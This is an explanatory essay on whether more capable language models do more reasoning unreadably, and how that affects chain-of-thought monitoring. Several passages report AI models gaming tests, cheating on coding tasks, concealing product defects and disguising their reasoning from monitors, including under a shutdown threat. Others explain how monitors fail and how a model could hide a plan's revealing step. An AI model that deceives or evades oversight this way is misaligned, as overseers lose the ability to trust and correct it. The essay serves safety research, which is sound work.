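# Whether More Capable AI Models Do More of Their Thinking in Forms Humans Cannot Read, and What That Means for Oversight

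## Readable and unreadable parts of a model's reasoning

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The most capable ones are now reasoning models, which write out working for themselves, sometimes pages of it, before they answer a question or take an action. People can read this working, called the chain of thought, and the companies that build the models rely on it to catch misbehaviour. The model also does a good deal of computation inside its network, in long lists of numbers that mostly mean nothing to a human reader. Some of that computation is reasoning in the ordinary sense, because it finds an intermediate result and uses it to get to the next one. Silent reasoning is reasoning that happens inside the network and never appears in the chain of thought.

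Researchers disagree about whether the unreadable part of a model's reasoning grows as models become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its new flagship model, reported that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, and that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought. Three days later, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI was progressively losing its ability to rely on written reasoning, partly because models had become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". It is hard to judge whether this is a general trend or specific to OpenAI's models without knowing where the unreadable reasoning occurs and what to measure it against.

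### How a language model computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the text so far, the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes what happens next. The network is a stack of layers, each of which is a stage of calculation. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer reads the vector, draws on earlier positions in the text, and writes its result back into the vector. After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one of the high-scoring tokens as the next token. One run from input to next token is called a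 forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

No engineer chose what the numbers in a model's activations stand for. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Those mechanisms can be odd. One small network learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. There is no codebook for activations, so a person cannot tell what they mean just by looking at them.

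A forward pass yields a single token. To produce a sentence, the program adds each new token to the end of the text and runs the network again. Suppose a model must multiply 47 by 36. It might write that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and that 47 times 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. When it does the addition, the network does not have to work out 1,410 again, because the figure is already in the text and enters at the first layer like any other input.

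The activations alone could not have done this for long. Information in the network travels only from earlier layers to later ones. A later position in the text can use information from an earlier one, but each layer can draw only on what the layers below it computed there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, and the text serves as the model's working memory. The length at which this becomes necessary varies with the network. Researchers call the longest run of dependent computation between two points of readable text the opaque serial depth, and designs that run the same layers several times before each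 token increase it.

This argument shows that the text must carry information when a task is hard, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use English words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think that present models mostly do not, because they are first trained to predict huge amounts of human writing and continue to use words roughly as people do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the same explanation.

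The later stage of training, reinforcement learning, could wear the habit away. It usually rewards the model for good final results without rewarding or punishing the chain of thought. Pachocki explains that OpenAI wanted this because it gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Pachocki claims only that the method lets OpenAI monitor the extra capability that comes from written reasoning. It does not make a model write down a bad intention that it can act on without writing.

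Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where a model cannot finish the task without a chain of thought, from propensity, where it could but tends to think out loud. Many of the problems people have caught by reading chains of thought may have been visible only because of propensity, but nobody knows how many. Propensity is a less reliable basis for oversight than necessity, since a reward for shorter text, or a model's awareness that it is being monitored, might be enough to change the habit.

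### What people can read, and with what

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the plain-language companion to the company's paper, describes a test in which Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Claude has to identify the animal as a spider to answer, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers found it in the activations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the model was using that step and the tool had not merely picked up a by-product. In another test, they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. The copy contained no arithmetic, but the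 lens showed "nine" and then, some layers later, "seven".

These steps are unwritten, but people can read them with the right tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a second tool, which turns an activation into English text. Neither tool produces anything like a transcript. The lens handles only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The autoencoder sometimes makes things up, including details about the input text that anyone can check and find false, so its developers look for recurring themes in its output and try to confirm them by other methods.

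Current tools leave much of a model's internal activity unread. The patterns that the Jacobian lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Other tools can read some of the rest, and much of it seems to be involved in producing fluent language, so the figure does not mean that nine tenths of Claude's reasoning is hidden. When Anthropic's researchers deleted the most active of the lens's patterns at every point in the text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. They also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those patterns. When asked, Claude then named the language as French, but it continued the passage in good Spanish. Claude evidently represented the passage's language in more than one place, and the lens reached only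 some of them.

The unreadable share is the part of a model's reasoning that neither its text nor any available tool shows to humans. A better tool can shrink this share without any change to the model. The share also depends on what access the observer has. For example, Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for OpenAI, had no access to the chain of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had to use an older model for comparison.

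Even inside the companies, people read only a little of this text. The reader is usually a monitor, which is a person or, far more often, another model that checks a model's reasoning or actions and flags whatever looks wrong, so that someone can block it or look more closely. OpenAI tests monitors with different information about Astra. One gets the chain of thought, another gets only actions and outputs, and a third gets all of it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the information it has, whether a model has a given property, such as cheating on a task. OpenAI scores it by checking the monitor's verdicts against known answers. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so it can fall because the model writes less or because the monitor reads poorly.

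Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list the conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The chain of thought has to exist, and hard reasoning has to need it. It has to be in language that people can read, and it has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The monitor then has to catch harmful behaviour when the text reveals it, and reading the text has to add something to watching the actions alone. They treat these conditions as a sequence, so if an early one fails, the later ones no longer matter. Silent reasoning threatens the first condition, but the later ones can also fail.

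### Share of what?

A claim that 90% of a model's reasoning is unreadable would mean very little unless the reader knew what the 90% was a percentage of.

One could measure the unread share of a model's reasoning as a percentage of all the arithmetic the network does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, but the forward pass behind it involves an enormous number of multiplications and a vector of thousands of numbers at every layer. By this measure, nearly everything is unread in every language model, weak or strong, and the figure would barely change if a model started writing down all its motives or stopped writing down any of them. Anthropic's deletion experiment is another reason to set this measure aside, because a small part of the activity carried most of the multi-step reasoning.

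It is more useful to count the dependent steps that a task needs, where each step uses the result of an earlier one. The unreadable share of steps is the fraction of these results that appear neither in the text nor in a tool's output. The argument that more capable models move their reasoning into the forward pass is a claim about steps, as are the arguments that the network's design is to blame and that developers decide how much their models write. Tests that forbid the chain of thought give only indirect evidence about the unreadable share, because they measure silent capability, which is what a model can do when it may not write. Silent capability indicates how many steps a model could leave out of the text, but not how many it does leave out when it is free to write.

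People who oversee models mostly care about decisions, so they need to know how many of a model's decisions have reasons that appear somewhere humans can read them. Monitorability tests try to measure this, and any argument about whether written reasoning can keep a model in check depends on it. The hopeful argument that greater capability also helps humans read models' reasoning, through better tools and monitors, is best understood as a claim about decisions too, because a tool that detects one bad motive may do its job even if it leaves thousands of steps unread.

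The share of a model's reasoning steps that humans can read can differ greatly from the share of its decisions that they can read. For example, a coding agent might write out forty steps of debugging, then decide within a single forward pass to weaken a test it cannot satisfy. An overseer could read almost every step but not the decision that matters. The overseer would much rather have an agent that does most of the debugging without writing it down but writes one line saying it will weaken the test because the deadline is close.

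Suppose a hypothetical model works on a task that needs n dependent steps and writes down a result after every k of them. It has no tools, so any step it doesn't write down is unreadable. The model writes n/k results and leaves n − n/k steps unwritten, so the unwritten share is 1 − 1/k.

| Steps needed (n) | Steps per written result (k) | Results written | Results unwritten | Unwritten share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
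| 12 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 92% |
| 48 | 6 | 8 | 40 | 83% |

Suppose a model works through a task of n steps and writes down only every kth result. On a 12-step task, the share of steps left unwritten rises with k, until at k = 12 the model writes only the answer. The share doesn't depend on n, so at k = 6 it is the same for a 48-step task as for a 12-step task. But the longer task gives a monitor eight results to read instead of two, because the amount of text depends on n/k.

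If better models have a larger k, and people also give them longer tasks, then chains of thought can get longer while the unwritten share of steps rises. Going from 12 steps at k = 3 to 48 steps at k = 6 doubles the number of written results, but the unwritten share still rises from 67% to 83%. A long transcript therefore doesn't prove that a model leaves less of its reasoning unwritten. Once k is large, the share also changes little with further increases. Raising k from 6 to 12 adds only about eight percentage points, though it halves the text a monitor gets on the same task. Whenever k is at least as large as n, the model can finish the task without writing anything before its answer, and for a harmful act that takes only a few steps, this threshold matters more than the unwritten share.

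Unlike the model in the illustration, real models write at uneven intervals, take some steps that matter far more than others, and often write more than they need to. The value of k describes what a model does, and the model's ability to reason silently only limits how large k could become.

### When the text itself fails

This counting assumes that once a result is in the text, someone can read it and learn from it. That assumption fails in several ways, and a fix for one may be useless for another.

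Schulz (2025) distinguishes neuralese, in which a model passes vectors instead of words from step to step, from encoded reasoning, in which it produces tokens whose meaning a reader cannot recover. Encoded reasoning includes linguistic drift, where the language departs from ordinary English; steganography, where innocent-looking text carries a hidden message; and alien reasoning, where the steps themselves are foreign to people. Drift is at least visible in the text. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own chains of thought, presumably because readers could not have followed the originals. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a legibility score, from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow. Such a score would not catch steganography, because the text looks normal. OpenAI's tests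 have found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in this way.

Reasoning text can be easy to read and still mislead. A model may have already settled on its answer and then write a justification for it. Or the tokens may give the network extra room to compute while their content has little to do with what it computes. In OpenAI's tests on health questions, a controlled change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Astra remained harder to monitor than its predecessor on those questions even when the two models' chains of thought were equally long, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the difference. Such reasoning might list many steps and still omit part of what determined the answer. Astra can also produce irrelevant text on request. When a prompt told it to think about anything except the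 trivia question it had to answer, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered correctly. The question required recall more than a chain of steps, so this result is little evidence of whether a model could do the same through a long piece of planning.

Some text is clear and honest, but there is far too much of it for people to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, mentions a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company now runs monitors on all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Long text can also confuse automated monitors. In two test cases, long chains of thought from GPT-5.6 Sol left the monitor confused about matters such as whether a user's approval came before or after the code ran. These are only two cases, though, and across OpenAI's tests longer chains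 of thought generally made monitoring easier.

Translating activations into text makes the problem of having too much to read worse. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run one over every token of a long transcript. At an illustrative 300 tokens per activation, a 10,000-token transcript would yield 3 million tokens of explanation for a single layer, which a monitor would then have to read.

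## The case that capability makes more of the reasoning unreadable

Pachocki and several other researchers expect a model's unwritten reasoning to grow more or less as a by-product of the model getting better. None of them lays the argument out in steps, but their remarks add up to something like this:

1. Training a model to predict text better lets it do more dependent steps in one forward pass.
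2. A model writes a step down mainly when it cannot finish the task without writing it.
3. So for any fixed task, the written part shrinks as models improve.

The conclusion is that more capable models take a larger share of their reasoning steps where people cannot read them.

The first premise rests on pretraining, the opening stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. People leave steps out when they write. A textbook might print "17 × 6 + 5 = 107" with no working, and a model in pretraining can't make notes before it predicts the 107. Unless it has memorised the line, it has to find 102 and add 5 within one forward pass. Writers often skip steps like this, and sometimes skip much more, so a model that predicts text better has probably learned to work out more of the missing steps. Researchers score prediction by perplexity, roughly the number of equally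 likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. An OpenAI team that included Pachocki reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought.

The second premise predicts that a model able to skip writing out its reasoning will do so, and the evidence for this comes mostly from Astra. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than earlier models and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty, according to passages of its system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that this goes together with the ability to do tasks without writing. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", as TNW reported in *Astra appears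 to think without showing its work* (2026).

### Pachocki's forecast and the people who share it

In early September 2026, a news report that Astra used recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before each token, caused some alarm among safety researchers. Pachocki replied on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. He also said that, for reasons that did not depend on architecture, chain-of-thought monitoring was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reproduces the post in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). Around the same time, Pachocki told reporters on a call that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

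Pachocki's essay gives three reasons for the decline, and the argument above covers only one of them, better pretraining. He also writes that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. A model with this skill could leave one incriminating line out of a long and otherwise informative chain of thought. This would lower the share of decisions people can read while hardly changing the share of steps they can read.

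The remaining reason is how people use the models. Today's reasoning models work in more complex settings than o1-preview did, and their reasoning is mixed with messages to people, exchanges with other AIs and tool use. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between them and the reasoning it leaves unsupervised. If supervision extends to the reasoning, a model could learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which again concerns decisions more than steps. Capability contributes only indirectly, because people give better models more complicated jobs.

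Pachocki's remarks to reporters are best read as a forecast about the present path, since he does not treat the decline as inevitable. He thinks OpenAI may be able to improve monitorability by learning how its different training objectives interact with the ways a model can use computing power on a problem. He also hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals. Even so, he expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

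A later result fits the forecast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* relates that, according to the system card, the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. But the two models are less than three months apart, and a test of evasion measures skill at hiding at least as much as it measures unwritten reasoning steps.

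Tomek Korbak, who was the 2025 monitorability paper's lead author and was working on alignment at OpenAI when Astra came out, attributed the drop to the model's greater intelligence and ruled out architecture as the cause, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'*. He also said that across a few generations of OpenAI's models, silent capability correlates strongly with controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. If that holds, two of Pachocki's three reasons may have a common source. The correlation is weak evidence for this, though, because almost everything about these models has improved at the same time.

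Redwood Research, in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, also expects models to get better at opaque reasoning as they become more capable. It adds that it is not obvious how opaque and readable reasoning will relate in future systems. This is a weaker position than Pachocki's, since a model can get better at opaque reasoning without using it for more of its work.

Mowshowitz accepts that capability gains explain a large part of Astra's decline, but he thinks the drop is too big for them to explain all of it. In *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, he complains that the essay leaves out other possible causes, such as architecture, changes in the training environments, and the many discussions of chain-of-thought monitoring now in models' training data. Outsiders cannot check most of this. OpenAI's staff have seen results that nobody else has, but blaming capability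 is also convenient for the company because it clears OpenAI's design choices. Mowshowitz points out that this explanation is the worst one for everyone else, because OpenAI could undo a mistake if it had made one.

### Reasons to expect less readable text

The premises so far concern reasoning steps that a model never writes down. People often make three further arguments alongside them, two of which are about whether humans can read what the model does write.

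Nick Andresen, an essayist, compares chains of thought with the history of English in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*. Speakers shorten and blur words to save effort, but only as far as other people can still understand them, and English took about a thousand years to become unrecognisable. A chain of thought has no such listener. Reinforcement learning that scores only results gives the same reward to an attempt reasoned in clear English and one reasoned in private shorthand, as long as both reach the right answer.

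This alone does not make a model's reasoning illegible either. There has to be some other advantage to departing from English, such as shorter text or a notation that works better for the problem.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote passages full of words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" with no recognisable meaning, and it seems to have used "watchers" for its human overseers. Yet Andresen reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were progressively easier to read than o3, so legibility rose along with capability over those releases. He suspects OpenAI deliberately fixed the problem. But the UK's AI Security Institute found the raw reasoning of a later model, Astra, "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", in the words of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, quoted in The Stack. OpenAI also warns developers in its guide to GPT-6.2 Astra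 that shorthand from the model's reasoning can appear in its final answers after long tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

If legibility does decay, a larger share of the model's steps becomes unreadable even though it does no more silent reasoning than before. A developer who notices the decay can apparently do something about it, so this argument works better as a description of what happens when nobody intervenes than as a prediction.

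The company pays for each token a model writes, and the user waits for it. Andresen argues that if a model can reach the same answer with less writing, it is cheaper to run, and training will reinforce the shorter reasoning.

That last step depends on the reward. A program that rewards only correct answers has no preference between a short correct attempt and a long one. Suppose instead that the developer charges for length:

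reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λT

Here T is the number of tokens written and λ is the penalty per token. Training favours writing out a step of t tokens only if doing so raises the probability of a right answer by more than λt. If, for illustration, λ is 0.0001 and a step takes 50 tokens, the penalty for writing it is 0.005. For a weak model, writing the step might raise the probability of a right answer from 90% to 97%, a gain of 0.07, so training favours writing it. For a stronger model, the probability might rise from 99.0% to 99.2%, a gain of only 0.002, so training favours leaving the step out.

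A penalty on tokens pushes a model to write only the steps it needs, and a more capable model needs to write fewer. This provides a mechanism for the second premise. The argument supports a rising share of unwritten steps, but it extends to unreadable decisions only where explaining a decision does little to help the model get the task right. Such cases may be common. For example, writing "I will weaken this test because I cannot satisfy it" does not help the model weaken the test.

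Efficiency favours readable reasoning in some ways but not others. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to match the stronger one. According to Andresen, the OpenAI researchers described the loss of capability from choosing the more readable option as "surprisingly small". Training is more efficient for models that reason in text than for those that reason in vectors. A model can learn from every token of an existing document in parallel, but one that passes vectors from one token to the next has to work through the document in order, which leaves expensive hardware idle.

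The third argument is that a system which surpasses people may think with concepts for which people have no words. Andresen compares this to explaining quantum physics in the vocabulary of an eight-year-old, which would lose most of the content. Pachocki, in a passage about alignment rather than monitoring, writes that smarter machines work on "higher-level concepts". Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, expects models to learn concepts that people fundamentally do not understand, perhaps within months. However, he was responding to the first reports about Astra's design, and his prediction concerned models with recurrent activations, which could reason privately for any length of time.

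This argument is about the vocabulary of a model's reasoning, which is separate from how much of the reasoning is written down. A model could write down every intermediate result in terms no human understands, or reason entirely in its activations with concepts from a school textbook. New concepts can be explained by defining them in terms of older ones, as mathematicians do all the time, but the definitions pile up. If it takes five sentences to explain a concept in terms of the layer below it, and each of those sentences needs five more, then a concept three layers above ordinary language takes 125 sentences. Translation therefore becomes impractical well before it becomes impossible. How well people can learn such concepts is partly an empirical question. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has offered a conjecture about it, and the chess program AlphaZero has been used in an experiment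 on it.

Many of the decisions that worry overseers can be described in ordinary words, such as switching off a monitor, copying a file to an outside server or doing badly on a test on purpose. The concepts argument applies better to decisions that have to be judged on technical grounds. If a model proposes a chip design for reasons that no engineer can follow, a reader may see the whole chain of thought and still not know whether the model put a flaw in the design.

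### Testing the inference

According to the first premise, better text prediction adds silent steps, but training can also remove steps. Someone who has learned that 12 × 12 is 144 no longer calculates it. Similarly, a model that recalls a result or immediately recognizes a familiar type of problem may write less because there is less to do. A test without a chain of thought would show higher silent capability whether the model did more steps silently or needed fewer steps. If tasks take fewer steps as models improve, some of the missing text reflects reasoning that no longer takes place, and a monitor loses less than the shorter text suggests.

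Models also improve in ways unrelated to the first premise. According to Andresen, each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was more capable and harder to understand than the last. Reasoning models broke this pattern because they improved by writing more. Longer chains of thought add readable text as they make a model more capable, but capability gained from pretraining lets a model do without that text. The conclusion holds only if the effect of pretraining is larger, and the premises give no reason why it must be.

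The second premise is false for any model that writes out its reasoning from habit, which Korbak and colleagues call propensity and distinguish from necessity. Astra's behaviour suggests that the length of its reasoning depends on more than need. Gizmodo notes that in one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it shorten the text disproportionately. The task was no easier. Astra was also unable to make itself easier to monitor when a prompt asked it to. Mowshowitz finds this very strange, since a person who wanted to show their work could do so.

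Habits can preserve readable reasoning as well as remove it. If a developer does not penalize a model for using tokens, or rewards it for explaining itself, a capable model may keep writing out steps that it could do silently. The second premise is therefore true to the extent that developers penalize written reasoning. Competition pushes them to do so, but the central step of the argument from capability still depends on a commercial decision. Axios reports that OpenAI did not intend Astra to write less of its reasoning, but a penalty on tokens could have had that effect without anyone planning it.

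The third premise concerns a fixed task, but people give better models harder work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research agents. Since March, their success rate has risen from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. The agents' total running time has also risen, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. For use outside the company, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold. These counts don't measure how long each request took, but people typically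 use these models for harder problems over longer periods.

So the total amount of written reasoning may well be growing. That undermines any prediction that overseers will have less to read, but not the claim that a larger share of the reasoning will be unreadable, as the earlier example of a 12-step and a 48-step task showed. For the unreadable share to fall, models would have to write down the added steps more often than the rest. This could happen when models work as agents, because an agent that spends hours on a large program has to issue commands, read the output and leave notes for later, and much of that has to be in text.

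The fixed task is often the one that matters to an overseer. Deciding to weaken a test, for example, takes about as many steps in an eight-hour job as in a ten-minute one. Because Astra seems unable to hide necessary reasoning inside innocent text, OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If the third premise is right, that class of tasks grows with every improvement in silent capability.

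Mowshowitz argues that even now the limit is looser than OpenAI suggests. A revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook can still write the train schedule in it. A model could likewise do most of the work for a harmful task in plain text, as long as each written step would look normal in a legitimate task. Only the reasoning that would reveal the plan would have to fit inside a forward pass.

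## Two opposing cases: developers' choices decide the matter, and capability can aid reading

The prediction that models will stop writing down reasoning they can do silently depends partly on whether developers penalize long reasoning. Some researchers attribute most losses of readability to training and design decisions that developers could make differently. Others accept that models will do more reasoning silently but doubt that people will be able to read less of models' reasoning, because capable models also take on longer tasks and can help people read the reasoning of other models.

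### How developers lose readable reasoning

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, listed the ways readable reasoning could disappear. Each item is something a developer does. The list does not include growth in capability, although they mention elsewhere in the paper that models will need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they get better at reasoning in their activations.

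Reinforcement learning that rewards only results may let the chain of thought drift away from readable English, especially if a developer greatly expands this kind of training. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) later reported that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make reasoning more monitorable, probably because the model settles into narrower and more predictable patterns. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives a reason to expect some benefit. Training favors the reasoning that best helps the model reach a rewarded answer, so useful thinking ends up in the text. The size of the gain depends on how the model is trained. Very hard training problems produced almost no gain, and longer contexts during training could reduce it even while performance rose. Developers of leading models are likely to want both very hard problems and longer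 contexts.

A developer can also grade the chain of thought itself, for example to make it shorter, tidier or less offensive. The text may then stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. An OpenAI team tried this in *CoT Monitoring* by adding a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought to the reward. Agents became more capable and better behaved with light training, but with heavy training they kept cheating at a significant rate and hid their intentions. The team concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the benefits of strong training on the chain of thought to keep it informative.

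Training pressure can affect the reasoning even when nobody grades it. The same network produces both the reasoning and the final output, so training the output to look good can change the reasoning too. Raters who see the chain of thought may let it influence their scores. And if developers use monitors to find and fix the loopholes that models exploit, the loopholes that remain after several rounds of training will tend to be those that models exploit without mentioning them.

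*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates some of this in experiments. A model that learned to produce safe-looking outputs also learned to produce safe-looking reasoning. In a second mechanism, rewarding the output strengthened the reasoning that came before it, because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely. Two changes to the training method improved monitorability and task performance over ordinary training, so in those experiments developers could have avoided the loss of monitorability without sacrificing task performance. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, rewards that fail to measure what the developer wants, and mentions cases in which reasoning text accidentally leaked into the grading.

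Developers also choose a model's architecture, and a model that reasons by passing vectors forward might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. Davies and Bearman write that nobody has confirmed such a design in a leading model, though the efficiency gains give companies a reason to want one, and how far design explains the decline in Astra is in dispute. Developers could also choose designs that leave less room for hidden computation. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes doing this by teaching a model to cut its forward passes short on easy tokens, though it is only a proposal so far.

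Developers don't deliberately choose everything that affects whether reasoning is readable. Reasoning leaks to the grader by mistake, for example. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train models whose weights they publish, calls today's readable reasoning a "happy accident". A company whose models' reasoning is readable by accident may not know which of its practices keep it that way.

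Korbak and colleagues recommend that, if monitorability falls during training, developers consider going back to an earlier version of the model or rejecting an architecture that hides reasoning. Going back works well if a mistake late in training caused the fall. If better text prediction caused it, going back means giving up the improvement in capability that the developer was training for.

### Training a model to be readable again

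If training made the reasoning less informative, different training might reverse that. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models whose chains of thought had been deliberately degraded. They rewarded each model for writing reasoning that helps predict its own output.

For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts. Attempt i consists of a chain of thought zᵢ and an output oᵢ, and it earns the reward

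rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the output after the prompt and a chain of thought, and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own chain of thought. The second measures how likely it is after a chain of thought, averaged over all n that the model wrote for that prompt.

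Suppose n is 4 and a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three chains. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had probability 0.8 after all four, the reward would be 0, because the model would probably have given that answer whichever chain it wrote. Apart from the division by length, the average reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who has already seen the prompt.

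Anwar and colleagues also cap the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the attempts, and they penalize the model if a given chain of thought starts to lead to different outputs than it did before. Without that penalty, a model could raise its reward by inventing a private code, for instance by writing an innocent phrase whenever it is about to cheat. The training does not use a monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to fool one.

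The first model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which Anwar and colleagues had trained to write less by penalizing long responses. In one test, its median chain of thought shrank from 681 tokens to 230. Another model gave the reasoning a single score from 0 to 4, based on whether it contained every step needed and whether a person could follow it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The table shows the repair's results on those questions, on the broad exam MMLU-Pro, and on AIME competition mathematics.

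| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 80% | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 82% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| AIME | 24% | 73% | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

Anwar and colleagues write in their abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates these figures. The recovery was weakest on mathematics, where long chains of steps presumably matter most. But accuracy rose, so the model became more readable without losing performance.

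The second model, a small Qwen, had learned to write code that passed the tests it could see but did not work, and to hide this from a monitor. It cheated on 86% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair, it cheated on 27% of attempts, the monitor caught 37% of those, and correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. When the repair left out the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of honest attempts, compared with 4% when the penalty was included.

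The third model, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-service agent and had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. Further documents described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model learned to disguise its reasoning without ever seeing an example of disguised reasoning. It denied known defects in 56% of relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of the denials. The repair cut the denial rate to 25% and raised the share caught to 93%.

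A model can become easier to monitor by admitting misbehavior or by misbehaving less, and much of the improvement in the coding experiment came from the latter. When Anwar and colleagues gave the repaired model's chains of thought to the original cheating model, the cheating model solved 48% of the problems, almost the same share as the repaired model. The repaired model had learned to write reasoning that leads to honest code. That is welcome, but an overseer who wants to know how much a model reveals when it does misbehave should look at the detection rate for the remaining cheating, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of it.

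Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models that nobody had degraded. On three safety benchmarks, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the text and from a simple probe of the activations. But they tested only controlled models and do not know whether the improvement lasts through later training or helps with failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

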